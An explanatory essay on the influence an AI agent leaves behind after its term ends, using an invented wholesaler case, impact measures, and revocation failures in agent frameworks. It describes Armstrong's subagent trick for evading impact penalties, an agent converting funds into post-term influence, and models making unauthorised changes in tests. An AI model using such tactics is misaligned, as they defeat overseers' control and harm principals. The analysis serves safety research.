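# Influence that survives when an AI agent gives back its accounts and funds

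## What an agent hands back and what stays behind

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with access to tools, accounts or money. An organisation can give an agent a job for a fixed period, then take back its logins, accounts and remaining money when the period ends. Much of the agent's work stays in place after this hand-back: contracts it signed are still binding, programs it started still run, and people it dealt with still act on what it told them. Surviving influence is the effect that an agent's past acts still have, after the hand-back, on what others do or can do. Anyone who gives an agent a fixed term has to decide how much of that influence should also end, pass to someone else or be disclosed.

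In an invented case, a wholesaler of machine parts puts an agent in charge of its buying and selling for twelve months. On the last day, the agent returns 14 credentials (passwords, access keys and signing rights) and $2.1 million. It keeps no credentials and has no hidden account, but six other things remain.

- A contract, signed at the end of month nine, obliges the wholesaler to buy all its bearings from one manufacturer for five years. It has 57 months left to run.
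- A subsidiary, which the agent formed to hold imported stock, has a hired director and a warehouse lease.
- Nine scheduled jobs reorder stock and change prices under the wholesaler's own system account. Three subagents (AI processes that an agent starts or instructs to do part of its work) collect quotes at an outside service, under an order that the service accepted late in month eleven.
- Some forty buyers at other firms have learned to take the agent's word on quality and delivery dates.
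- Suppliers hold a year of the wholesaler's sales prices and volumes, which the agent sent them to get better terms.
- The wholesaler now orders through a system that the agent built and kept rewriting, and nobody on the staff can follow it.

A human purchasing manager who resigned might leave a similar list, which is one reason not to treat everything on it as a fault.

### Agent, principal, mandate and term

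Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on its computer systems, defines an agent as software that takes in information, keeps an internal state and uses tools to pursue defined goals within assigned permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, stresses action, so its definition covers systems that act on outside services but not chatbots that only produce text. The wholesaler's agent meets both definitions.

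The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, here the wholesaler. The mandate is the task and the powers that the principal gives the agent, with any limits. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a mandate more strictly, as a record that the principal creates by an act of authorisation and can revoke, and from which the agent's behaviour on the principal's behalf originates. Revoking the record does not undo what the agent has already done under it. The paper also warns that what the principal meant and what the agent took it to mean may differ, and that the difference carries over into later behaviour. If the wholesaler wrote "secure our supply of bearings", it may have meant a few months' stock.

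The term is the period after which the mandate ends. *Agent Contracts* (2026) writes it as a pair, *T* = (*t*<sub>start</sub>, *τ*), a starting time and a duration. The agent's contract terminates once *t* − *t*<sub>start</sub> > *τ*, or sooner if the agent exhausts any one of its budgets. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to single permissions. Each has its own expiry, and a permission that an agent passes on cannot outlast the original: *τ*<sub>*i*+1</sub> ≤ *τ*<sub>*i*</sub>. Under that rule, no permission that the wholesaler's agent passed on would still be valid in month thirteen. But the inequality doesn't limit the bearings contract, which is an obligation rather than a permission to act. The agent needed its authority only for the few seconds it took to sign, and the resulting obligation has its own duration.

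### Why agents gather resources, and what a deadline limits

An agent with an open-ended goal, such as raising the wholesaler's profits with no end date, will achieve more if it has more money, more information and a longer working life. These help with a great many other goals too, a pattern called instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces the idea to Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 and defends a qualified form of it: power does serve most goals, but often one cannot rank an agent's options by power without already knowing its goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the inference that an agent will pursue power because power is useful to it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad still would not rob a bank to get it. A deadline weakens the incentive to gain power,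 because resources that only help later are of little use to an agent whose goal ends early. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that plans only *N* steps ahead and so never builds capabilities that would help only after step *N*. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), thinks short horizons might well help, and adds that a short-horizon agent is likelier to give up a form of power once it has finished using it. But Carlsmith also notes that people want long tasks done, that training on long tasks may produce long horizons, and that a capable agent can do a lot of harm in a short time.

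The wholesaler's deadline ended the agent's permissions, but it did not necessarily shorten the agent's planning horizon, and it did not limit how long the effects could last. *Task (AI goal)*, an article about bounded goals on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, separates horizon from effects with the example of a magic broomstick that must fill a cauldron by 1 p.m. The goal concerns only events before that hour, but nothing in it forbids the broomstick from destroying the world afterwards. Suppose the purchasing agent's goal covers only twelve months of profit, and the bearings manufacturer offers a large discount in months ten to twelve in return for five years of exclusivity. The agent should accept, since the discount falls inside its horizon and nearly all the cost falls outside. A short horizon therefore removes one motive for entrenchment, but it also removes a reason to care about the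 next four years and nine months. Surviving influence can be large even if Thorstad is right and agents never seek power for its own sake.

### Unreturned access, wanted results, influence and control

An incomplete hand-back is a failure to return access or money that the principal was entitled to collect. *Lingering Authority* (2026) studies a small version of this in coding agents. An agent has to copy a timeout setting from one source file into a second, and the surrounding system opens the second file only when the work requires it. The title refers to access that stays open after that part of the work has ended. In the wholesaler's case, examples would be an unreturned fifteenth credential or a login to the manufacturer's ordering site that the agent had copied to a subagent. Either could be fixed by finding it and cancelling it. But the wholesaler's agent kept nothing of this kind,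 and all six leftovers remain, so a better search for credentials would not have removed any of them.

Some lasting effects are what the principal asked for. Full shelves in month thirteen are an intended result, and an agent that left no lasting effect would have wasted the year. Whether an effect belongs here depends on the mandate and has little to do with how long the effect lasts. A single act often has some effects the principal asked for and others it did not. The agent got the wholesaler the guaranteed supply of bearings it wanted, but in exchange accepted a clause that bars the company from buying bearings anywhere else, which nobody at the company chose.

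Surviving influence includes both halves of that contract, because it covers every lasting difference to what others do or can do, wanted or unwanted. The suppliers' price data counts because next year they will negotiate knowing the wholesaler's margins, which they would not have known without the agent's messages. The subsidiary, which owes rent, also counts. How much influence there is depends on the baseline, the course of events we compare the agent's effects with, and choosing a baseline is a separate problem.

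Residual control is narrower. It is the part of surviving influence that the agent, or something acting for it, could still steer. A workable test is whether anything on the agent's side can still respond to events:

- The bearings contract cannot. Its text is fixed, and the agent has no more power to change it than a stranger has.
- The price data cannot either. The suppliers have it and will use it as they like.
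- The three subagents can. When one quote comes in high they look for another, on instructions that the agent wrote. The nine scheduled jobs respond too, but only by fixed rules and inside an account that the wholesaler controls.
- With the subsidiary, everything turns on whose instructions the director follows. If the agent returned the mailbox it used to instruct the director, control has passed to the wholesaler.
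- The buyers' trust gives the agent nothing while it is switched off. If a competitor put the same agent to work next month, under the same name, some of the forty would probably follow its advice.
- The ordering system may be the most awkward case. Anyone who wants to change it has a strong reason to bring the agent back, and the agent would then have a large say in how it changes.

The size of an effect can be very different from the degree of control over it. Over five years, the price data might well cost the wholesaler more than anything else on the list, yet no one acting for the agent can steer its effect. The subagents may cost the wholesaler very little, but they are the clearest case of control. Stopping a process deals with them but doesn't affect the data.

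### Where present decommissioning rules stop

Retiring agents is becoming routine work. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* cites a KPMG survey from the second quarter of 2026 of more than 200 senior leaders at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, which put adoption of agents at 53%. Two documents describe in some detail how to retire an agent. Neither binds a private wholesaler, but they show what careful institutions currently think the job involves.

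South distinguishes revocation, which cancels an agent's active credentials and ends its current session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and all its access rights. An agent with revoked credentials may keep its registration and trust relationships, which an attacker could revive. To de-provision an agent in a company, the central identity provider, the system that verifies identities, first deletes the agent's identity, which invalidates its credentials. It then notifies every connected organisation, and each one removes the agent from its access lists. Finally, the company transfers or decommissions any "stateful resources" the agent owns. South concedes that revocation remains largely unsolved where an agent has passed tokens down a chain that no central server checks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise rates revocation as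 harder than offboarding a human employee.

That last step, on stateful resources, is the closest South comes to addressing surviving influence. A broad reading of the phrase could include the ordering system, but the failures South warns of concern access, data and compliance: a persistent backdoor, exploitable data left behind and trouble with auditors. The word "owns" also excludes most of the list, because the wholesaler owns the subsidiary and is itself the party to the bearings contract, the suppliers hold the price data, and no one owns the buyers' trust.

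The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) requires government agencies to plan the decommissioning of an AI system, analyse its impact on operations and stakeholders, and tell employees, partners and users in advance. They must then keep the compliance records, shut down and wipe the computing resources, and deliver a final report. On 4 June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency issued an *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, which also requires agencies decommissioning an agent to shut down its processes, decommission its data or memory, and remove or repurpose the tools, logs and resources unique to it. The stated risks are lingering access, unintended agent activity, security exposure, and continuing operational or compliance problems.

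The impact analysis is the most promising part, but an agency uses it to find what will break when the system goes, so that it can keep the service running. It is not designed to find influence that will carry on. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, likewise recommends a dependency analysis so that retiring an agent does not break the systems that rely on it.

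The Australian statements would help the wholesaler in some ways. The analysis should expose the dependence on the ordering system. Notifying partners would let the forty buyers know that the agent has gone, and the shutdown should catch the nine scheduled jobs if the staff know that the jobs belonged to the agent. The three subagents are harder to deal with because they run on someone else's machines. The addendum tells agencies to monitor agents in third-party systems and to define accountability for data that passes between them, but these duties apply while the system is operating, and the decommissioning statement has no equivalent. None of the decommissioning duties requires anyone to list the commitments the agent made, review whether they should stand, or find out who received its information.

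*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that once an agent has changed another organisation's system or sent information out, shutting the agent down may not be able to undo it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a principal ends an agency relationship at common law by revoking it, and the legal position of the agent's earlier acts depends on the terms of the revocation document. It is also unsettled whether an agent keeps its contract obligations when its developer updates the underlying model, according to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026).

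Wiping an agent can also make the leftovers worse. If the wholesaler deletes the agent's memory, it may lose the only usable explanation of its own ordering system and any record of what the agent promised the forty buyers. The Australian duty to keep compliance records helps, though a record can satisfy an auditor without explaining a reorder rule. The practitioners IT Brew interviewed disagree about how much to remove. Will Pocknell of the technology firm Insight describes a clean-up so thorough that it is almost as if the agent had never existed. Guy Bourgault of Concentrix, also a technology company, would audit the agent's last 60 days of activity, then deactivate it without fully removing it and archive its prompts and knowledge base. Bourgault's approach suits the wholesaler better, but 60 days is too short. The audit would cover the order for the three subagents, late in month eleven,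 but miss the five-year bearings contract the agent signed at the end of month nine.

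## Measuring the influence that remains

An audit of the last 60 days shows what the agent did recently, but the wholesaler also needs to know how much the agent has changed its position. Measuring that requires another course of events to compare against and a way to score the difference. AI safety researchers have worked on both problems since the late 2010s. An impact measure scores an agent by how far it changes the world relative to a baseline. Researchers designed these measures to train agents that don't cause damage while pursuing a goal, but the same calculation applies to what an agent leaves behind.

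*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that has to cross a room quickly and breaks a vase in its path, because its designers rewarded only speed. Designers can't list every possible side effect in advance, so the paper proposes subtracting a general penalty from the agent's reward. The reward becomes *r* − *β* · *d*(*s*; *s*′), where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state the agent brings about, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* is the distance between them, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. The agent will still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the task is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

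### The attainable-utility penalty

Distance between two states of the world is hard to define, since almost any action rearranges an enormous number of atoms. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed measuring something else: how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve goals other than its own. They call the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the penalty as an average:

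PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)|

- *s* is the current state of the world and *a* is the action under consideration.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
- *N* is the number of auxiliary goals, which the designer adds purely for measurement, and *i* runs over them.
- *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the total score the agent could expect on goal *i* if it took action *a* now and pursued goal *i* as well as possible from then on. Later points count for somewhat less.
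- The vertical bars mean that a rise and a fall of the same size count equally.

The designer multiplies the penalty by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The 2019 version used a plain sum and divided it by a scaling term.

Three invented auxiliary goals show how the penalty works when the wholesaler's agent considers signing the bearings contract. Signing raises the attainable score for keeping bearings in stock from 60 to 90, lowers the score for switching to a cheaper manufacturer next year from 70 to 20, and leaves the score for opening a second warehouse at 50. The penalty is the average size of these changes, (30 + 50 + 0)/3, or about 26.7. If only losses counted, as in the measure Krakovna and colleagues prefer, it would be 50/3, or about 16.7.

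Turner and colleagues use a case about shutdown to explain why they penalise an agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it. Suppose the agent would be shut down if it did nothing. By hiding, it would keep its ability to score on every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalise hiding. The same reasoning applies to the wholesaler's last day. If the company will collect the funds even if the agent does nothing, then returning them changes nothing and keeping them counts as a large change.

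The weight on the impact penalty is hard to set. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that as a designer lowers it step by step, the agent may go directly from doing nothing to doing harm.

### Three baselines and a human buyer

The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that step, but there are other baselines, and each one creates its own odd incentives.

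The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent was switched on. Krakovna and colleagues test it in a sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent is penalized for making the starting state unreachable, so it takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. In the wholesaler's case, a rise in steel prices or a competitor's bankruptcy would count as the agent's influence.

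Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted removes those outside changes, but it requires estimating how the year would have gone. That world may also not be the realistic alternative, since without the agent the wholesaler would have employed a human buyer. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy, whose baseline is an agent that always delegates to a human, although Kosoy uses it to judge performance rather than impact. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction isn't always safe, using the example of a driver who stops steering on a highway.

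The third baseline, usually called stepwise inaction, is doing nothing at this step. It penalizes each act once, when the agent takes it, and never penalizes a pause, but it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The usual fix is to simulate two futures, one with the action and one without, and leave the agent idle afterward in both. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later moment, which leaves out anything that happens after it. A twelve-month simulation would cover one year of the five-year bearings contract. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones.

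### Fifty points out of eighty

Suppose the agent's goal is sales volume, and someone can forecast it for the five years after the term. In this invented example, the forecast would be 100 if the agent had never acted. On the last day of the term, while the agent still holds $2.1 million that it would spend to increase sales, the forecast is 180. Once the money goes back to the owners, who may spend it on something else, the forecast falls to 150. The agent added 80 to the forecast, and returning the money removed 30 of that, leaving 50.

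That figure of 50 depends on the baseline:

| Compared with | Baseline score | Points that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 90 | 60 |
| The agent never acting | 100 | 50 |
| A human buyer in the agent's place | 130 | 20 |
| The agent doing nothing on the last day | 150 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the wholesaler collects the funds in any case, so everything the agent signed earlier is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. A stepwise penalty would have applied to those acts when the agent took them, so it can guide an agent during the year, but it can't measure the influence that remains at the end.

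The score of 50 combines influence the wholesaler wanted with influence it didn't. If the wholesaler meant to secure its supplies for years, perhaps 35 points come from things it asked for, such as reliable deliveries, and 15 from the exclusivity clause and the sales data that the agent traded for better terms. A second company with exactly the same scores might have wanted only a few months' stock, in which case the split might be 10 wanted and 40 unwanted. The measure gives 50 for both companies because it uses only the scores. Averaging over more goals wouldn't help, because the difference lies in what each company asked for. Lindner and colleagues make the general point that the size of an impact does not show whether the impact is good. A designer could weight the auxiliary goals by what the principal values, but would then have to write those values down for every situation, which an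 impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses permission instead of a baseline. It counts the changes the agent made that the user had not authorised. This makes a different kind of split, which shows whether the agent overstepped but not how much harm followed. The wholesaler's agent had signing rights, so the bearings contract might well count as authorised.

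### When restoring the baseline undoes the work

The wholesaler might try to avoid the problem by requiring the agent to restore everything to how it would have been without the agent. An agent that took this literally would sell off the stock, release the reliable suppliers and tell the forty buyers to ignore its advice, until the forecast fell to 100 and the company had lost the 35 points it paid for.

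Researchers call it offsetting when an agent undoes the effects of its task to bring the world closer to a baseline, here the world in which the agent never acted. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so after collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt.

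An agent should sometimes offset its own actions. If it opens the front door to go shopping, for example, it should close the door again, or the wind may knock something over. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should undo what was only a step towards the task, like opening the door, and leave alone what follows from completing it, like the unbroken vase. By that test, the agent should end the subsidiary's warehouse lease if it served a single shipment, but leave the shelves full. The bearings contract is harder to classify because it is both the means of securing the supply and the secured supply itself. Lindner and colleagues have no version of the test for tasks without a clear finishing point, such as running a purchasing desk for a year.

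Another option is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the good result lasts, so that it has no reason to undo it. But Lindner and colleagues note that this would give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, which is a strange incentive for an agent with a fixed term. The stepwise baseline removes all incentive to offset, including the reason to close the door. The agent would also gain nothing by ending the lease, because it is penalized only once, when it takes the lease on.

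Old changes are also more dangerous to reverse than recent ones. Naiff and Goel (2023) observe in *Low-impact agency* that undoing a change much later can cause severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. For example, the subsidiary's director may have left another job to take the position.

### Armstrong's subagent

AUP scores what the agent itself could do. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong showed that an agent can hold that score steady while something it built pursues the goal. In his simplest example, from the post *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, the agent is a robot in a long corridor. It earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the wall contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can go anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The designer adds one auxiliary goal, pressing a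 red button that only a teleporting robot can reach, so the agent's attainable score on that goal depends on how many steps it is from a teleporter.

At the start, the nearest teleporter is two steps away. Under a heavy penalty, the agent zigzags down the corridor to stay two steps from a teleporter, and it reaches the blue button without gaining any power. The measure works in this setup, but Armstrong then gives the agent the parts for a second robot.

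1. The agent builds the subagent while standing two steps from a teleporter. Its own best route to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter, so its score on that goal does not change and it pays no penalty.
2. It programs the subagent before switching it on. In a longer post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong has the subagent stand still for two turns and then do whatever the agent wanted. During those two turns it could neither help nor hinder an agent that set off for the red button, so switching it on costs nothing either.
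3. From then on, the agent does nothing. The penalty compares its action with ∅, and its action is ∅, so every term is |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)| = 0.
4. The subagent walks into a teleporter, becomes powerful and presses the blue button.

With the never-acting baseline, idleness no longer guarantees a zero penalty, which narrows the loophole but doesn't close it. In another of Armstrong's worlds, the agent has to stay at least eight squares from a red button, so it needs 28 turns to reach the blue one by a winding route. A subagent can go straight there in 9 turns, which saves time if the agent can build it in fewer than 19. The subagent still can't cross the red button, because the agent could then score on the red-button goal just by waiting. It also can't take orders, because if it obeyed when the agent called out a direction, its reach would count as the agent's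 own.

So the agent gets around the measure by giving up control. Residual control, the influence an agent can still steer, raises its measured power, but influence it has let go of need not. Armstrong asks how a subagent with a fixed program differs from a boulder rolling along the same path, and the bearings contract is like that boulder. Armstrong concludes more generally that an agent can evade this kind of penalty by restricting its own future actions, and a hand-back restricts them almost completely. With no keys and no money, the wholesaler's agent has hardly any power left to measure, but all six leftovers remain.

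Armstrong's worlds are tiny, and the robots in them know exactly how their machines will behave. Armstrong grants that a long list of auxiliary goals would constrain a subagent in many ways at once, but replies that the agent only needs a lower penalty than its other options carry, not a penalty of zero. A commenter on the teleporter post called the problem the main open challenge in impact measurement. Naiff and Goel add that the agent doesn't need to build anything, since it could persuade a human to do the work. The subsidiary's director would be an obvious person to persuade.

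One solution is to measure features of the world, such as prices or stock levels, instead of the agent's abilities. According to Armstrong, the agent can't use subagents to get around such a measure if the baseline is the agent never acting, but it can with the stepwise baseline. But the never-acting baseline also makes the agent put the vase back on the belt.

### How a partial duty moves the gains

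The teleporter agent shifted its gains from a place where they counted to a place where they did not. The same reasoning applies to any duty that covers only part of what an agent leaves behind, with or without subagents:

1. The agent's goal gives weight to what happens after the term.
2. The agent can serve that goal after the term in several ways, for instance through money it holds or contracts it has signed.
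3. The duty takes away some of these gains and leaves others.
4. The agent can convert gains that the duty covers into gains that it does not cover, and loses less by converting them than by giving them up.

The agent therefore has a reason to convert the funds before the term ends. In the example, they are worth 30 points to the goal while the agent holds them and nothing after the hand-back. If the agent spends them in the last month on five years of prepaid advertising that adds 20 points, it loses a third of their value but raises the forecast after the hand-back from 150 to 170. This leaves 70 points of influence instead of 50, even though the agent returns every dollar it still holds.

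Lindner and colleagues describe the same shift at a chemical plant. The designers penalise an AI system for the mass of waste it releases, so it chooses a reaction that produces little waste, but most of that waste is toxic.

Premise 4 is the easiest to attack in practice, because requiring approval for large late purchases would make conversion harder. Premise 3 would be false if the duty covered everything, but then someone would have to find and measure everything. Having a reason to do something also isn't the same as doing it, which was Thorstad's point about the bank. An agent might respect the purpose of the duty and leave the money alone.

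The most direct reply is to deny premise 1. If the agent cares only about the twelve months of its term, 20 points of later sales are worth nothing to it, and it has no reason to buy the advertising. I think this reply succeeds against the claim that the agent would deliberately spend money to gain influence after its term.

Making an agent care only about its own term does not prevent lasting influence if the penalty for that influence applies during the term. Suppose the wholesaler lowers the agent's score for every contract that outlasts month twelve, and the bearings manufacturer offers the same discount for either five years of exclusivity or a monthly copy of the wholesaler's sales data. An agent that cares only about this year's profit will hand over the data. It switches to a form of influence that the score doesn't count, even though it doesn't care what happens after month twelve,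 because it can trade lasting effects for a discount now. Agents designed not to prefer a later shutdown leave a similar gap, since an agent can be indifferent to when it stops and still leave considerable influence behind.

Agents can also leave unwanted changes behind without any motive to do so. *Task Success Is Not Enough* gave 201 short office tasks to 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. None of the tasks rewarded the models for having influence afterwards. The agent still made a change that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of runs that achieved the user's goal. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes affected someone outside the workspace. Many of the changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question but acted instead in 38.8% of cases. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026),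 a test of coding agents, uses the term "harmful success" for completing a harmless task but causing unintended harm, and warns that the success may reassure the user so that the harm goes unnoticed.

### What followed the early measures

The first tests of these penalties used grids with a few dozen states. In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. With only one auxiliary goal, which was generated automatically, the AUP agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects in a task where new cells appear at random. In the three tasks without random new cells, a cruder penalty on any change from the starting state did about as well or better on side effects, but earned less reward. The researchers counted only damage to existing patterns as a side effect, so the results provide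 little evidence about contracts or subagents.

Later researchers kept parts of the idea. Naiff and Goel suggested replacing the formula with models trained on human ratings of impact. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline and the difference *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅), but penalises only changes for the worse. This avoids penalising helpful acts, but it also lets an agent gain power without penalty.

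*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives AUP a smaller role, ranking it fourth of five objectives, below deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, and above the task itself. It separately requires any subagents the agent creates to obey shutdown commands too. This accounts for Armstrong's result by no longer relying on a measure of the agent's own power to restrain what the agent builds. However, the requirement can only help with things that someone can switch off, such as the three subagents collecting quotes.

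## Delegated work and subagents that keep running

The wholesaler's three subagents are harder to stop than they look, because they run on an outside service's machines and the wholesaler can only ask the service to stop them. Suppose the order that the service accepted in month eleven covers quotes and also requires the service to reserve stock whenever a supplier's price falls below a set figure. The wholesaler owes a deposit for each reservation. On the last day of the term, the wholesaler cancels the order, revokes the agent's credential and confirms that the agent's own process has ended. All three steps succeed, but when a price falls below the set figure in month thirteen, the wholesaler still receives a bill for a deposit.

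### From permission to effect

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, divides the path from a permission to its result into five parts, *g* → *a* → *c* → *F* → *e*. For the deposit, they are:

- *g*, the grant. The wholesaler allows the agent to place orders with outside services.
- *a*, the authorisation. The service checks the agent's credential and accepts this particular order.
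- *c*, the carrier, meaning whatever holds the accepted order and moves it along. Here it is an entry in the service's job queue, and then the subagents that work on it.
- *F*, the effect frontier, the last point at which anyone can still prevent the effect. Here it is the moment when the supplier's system accepts a reservation.
- *e*, the effect. The supplier sets the stock aside and the wholesaler owes the deposit.

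The wholesaler's three steps all concern the early part of this path. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a similar case, in which a job queue has already accepted a message and a provider already holds a reservation when the shutdown begins. They explain what each kind of confirmation leaves open:

- A cancellation receipt confirms that the service got the request and tried to act on it. Two common standards for agents, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, treat cancellation as an attempt and do not guarantee that the work has stopped.
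- A revoked token no longer works for anyone who presents it. But the agent may have used it to obtain other credentials, and a job that the service has already accepted may never present it again.
- An ended process confirms that one program has stopped on one machine. It gives no information about queues, timers or programs elsewhere.

Expiry dates have the same weakness. If the service checks the wholesaler's permission only when it accepts an order, an order accepted in month eleven stays valid after the permission expires.

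Revocation withdraws the grant. Closure is a stronger condition, met only when no work authorised under the mandate can still cause an effect that the principal rejects. Santos-Grueiro takes this to mean that the agent can obtain no new authorisations and that no earlier authorisation can still lead to a rejected effect. Work that cannot cause such an effect may continue. If the wholesaler wants the remaining quotes and objects only to the reservations, the subagents can keep collecting quotes, provided the service can no longer reserve anything.

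### Cancellation and timeouts in six frameworks

Companies often build agents with a framework, a software library that supplies the code for running tools, pausing for approval and cancelling work. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause and cancel controls in six open-source frameworks. Each test, or probe, was the smallest workflow that could reveal one specific failure. Ordinary functions replaced the AI model, so the result depended only on the framework. The tool's "effect" was to add a line to a log, which recorded when this happened.

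Khan decided what would count as a failure before running each probe. In the cancellation probe, someone cancels a run while a tool is working. The framework fails if it confirms the cancellation and the line appears in the log afterwards. In the timeout probe, it fails if it reports a timeout and the line appears later.

| Framework | After a cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Late effect from a blocking tool, none from an interruptible one | Late effect |
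| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect from a blocking tool | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect from a blocking tool, none from an interruptible one | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect from a blocking tool, none from an interruptible one | No late effect; refuses to set a timeout on a blocking tool |
| CrewAI | Late effect from a blocking tool | Reports the timeout only after the effect, past the deadline |
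| LangGraph.js | Late effect even from an interruptible tool | Late effect |

Every framework failed the cancellation probe in some form. A blocking tool runs on a separate thread of execution, which the framework can stop waiting for but cannot stop. An interruptible tool gives control back at intervals, and Khan found that cancelling it worked in three of the Python frameworks. LangGraph.js runs on JavaScript, which has no way to interrupt such a tool once it has started. Someone who presses "cancel" usually won't know which kind of tool is running.

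The timeout results vary more, which suggests that designers can avoid the problem. The OpenAI kit does not allow a timeout on a tool that the framework cannot stop, which seems the most honest of the six designs.

Khan also ran the probes on Temporal, an engine that records each step of a long job so the job can survive a crash. A blocking task that never reported back to the engine still took effect after the cancellation. When the same task reported back regularly, it received the cancellation and had no effect. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour, so it is not a bug, but a company that adopts such an engine still has to write its tasks to check for cancellation.

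These probes show that late effects can happen, but not how often. Each involves a single tool that is already running, so the delay is short compared with the weeks the wholesaler's order spends in a queue. Khan found 13 public reports of failed stop controls, two of them about cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph workflow ignored a cancellation, and in the other, a LlamaIndex job continued to completion after the run it belonged to had ended. Khan treats 13 as a lower bound, and most of the reports come from the project with the largest public issue tracker.

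Khan's remedy is to route every effect through a gate outside the framework. Once a run is cancelled, the gate refuses any further effects from it. The gate blocked every failure Khan had measured, provided no tool could bypass it. The wholesaler could put such a gate in front of its own stock and pricing systems, but not inside the outside service. That gate would stop the nine scheduled jobs even if nobody had found them all.

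### A request that had already passed the check

Waiting for a revocation to reach every server may not solve the problem, because a system can report that the revocation is complete too early. Santos-Grueiro at first assumed that waiting would work for Kafka, a system in which programs send messages to servers called brokers, which append them to a log. The test deleted the rule that allowed one program to write to one log. After Kafka reported that the deletion was complete, a broker that had not yet applied it accepted a forbidden message in 10 of 10 trials.

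Santos-Grueiro then waited until every broker had applied the deletion, after which no new request could pass the permission check. But Santos-Grueiro had earlier paused one request just after it passed the check, and when released, that request still added its message to the log.

The analysis should not have ended at the permission check, because the effect frontier came later, at the write to the log. All the brokers had applied the deletion, so proving that they had would not have helped.

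The repair, called Effect Fence, labels each request with the version of the permission under which it passed the check. The request also holds a lease, a record that it is still in progress, until the broker has written its message. Revocation closes that version, blocks new leases under it and waits for existing ones to end. With the fence, no forbidden message got through in 10 trials, and all 10 permitted ones did. Both closing and waiting are necessary. When Santos-Grueiro closed the version without waiting, or waited without closing it, the old request got through in all eight runs of each variant. The full fence reduced the system's throughput by 15 to 19%, a rough figure because the tests did not control the load on the machines. It covers only a fixed group of brokers and one way of writing messages.

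Santos-Grueiro found similar gaps in other systems. In NATS, which passes messages between programs, an operator can delete all stored messages and see every counter at zero. Even then, a program that had already received a message published its result in all 30 trials. In Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, a request that had already passed its permission check still went through in all 30 trials after Santos-Grueiro deleted the permission. Santos-Grueiro chose the systems for variety and introduced delays on purpose, so the counts do not measure how often this happens in normal use.

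Three kinds of repair worked in these tests, and each has a counterpart in the wholesaler's order:

- *Bind* ties the work to exactly what someone approved. The order could name one part, a maximum quantity and a single reservation, so that a repeat has no effect.
- *Re-enter* checks permission again just before the effect. The service would ask the wholesaler's system whether the order still stands each time it was about to reserve stock.
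- *Fence* refuses new work and waits for old work to finish. The service would stop making reservations and report back only when none was in progress.

All three require the service's cooperation. If the service offers none of them, a wholesaler gains nothing by sending more cancellation requests or checking the order's status every hour.

### Zhu and Wang's protocol and its three verdicts

The wholesaler's agent placed orders in many places, and closing each one separately can miss work that is passing between them. Suppose the quote service has just sent a reservation request to a supplier. The service correctly reports that it has no work left, and the supplier correctly reports that it has received nothing, but the request arrives a minute later.

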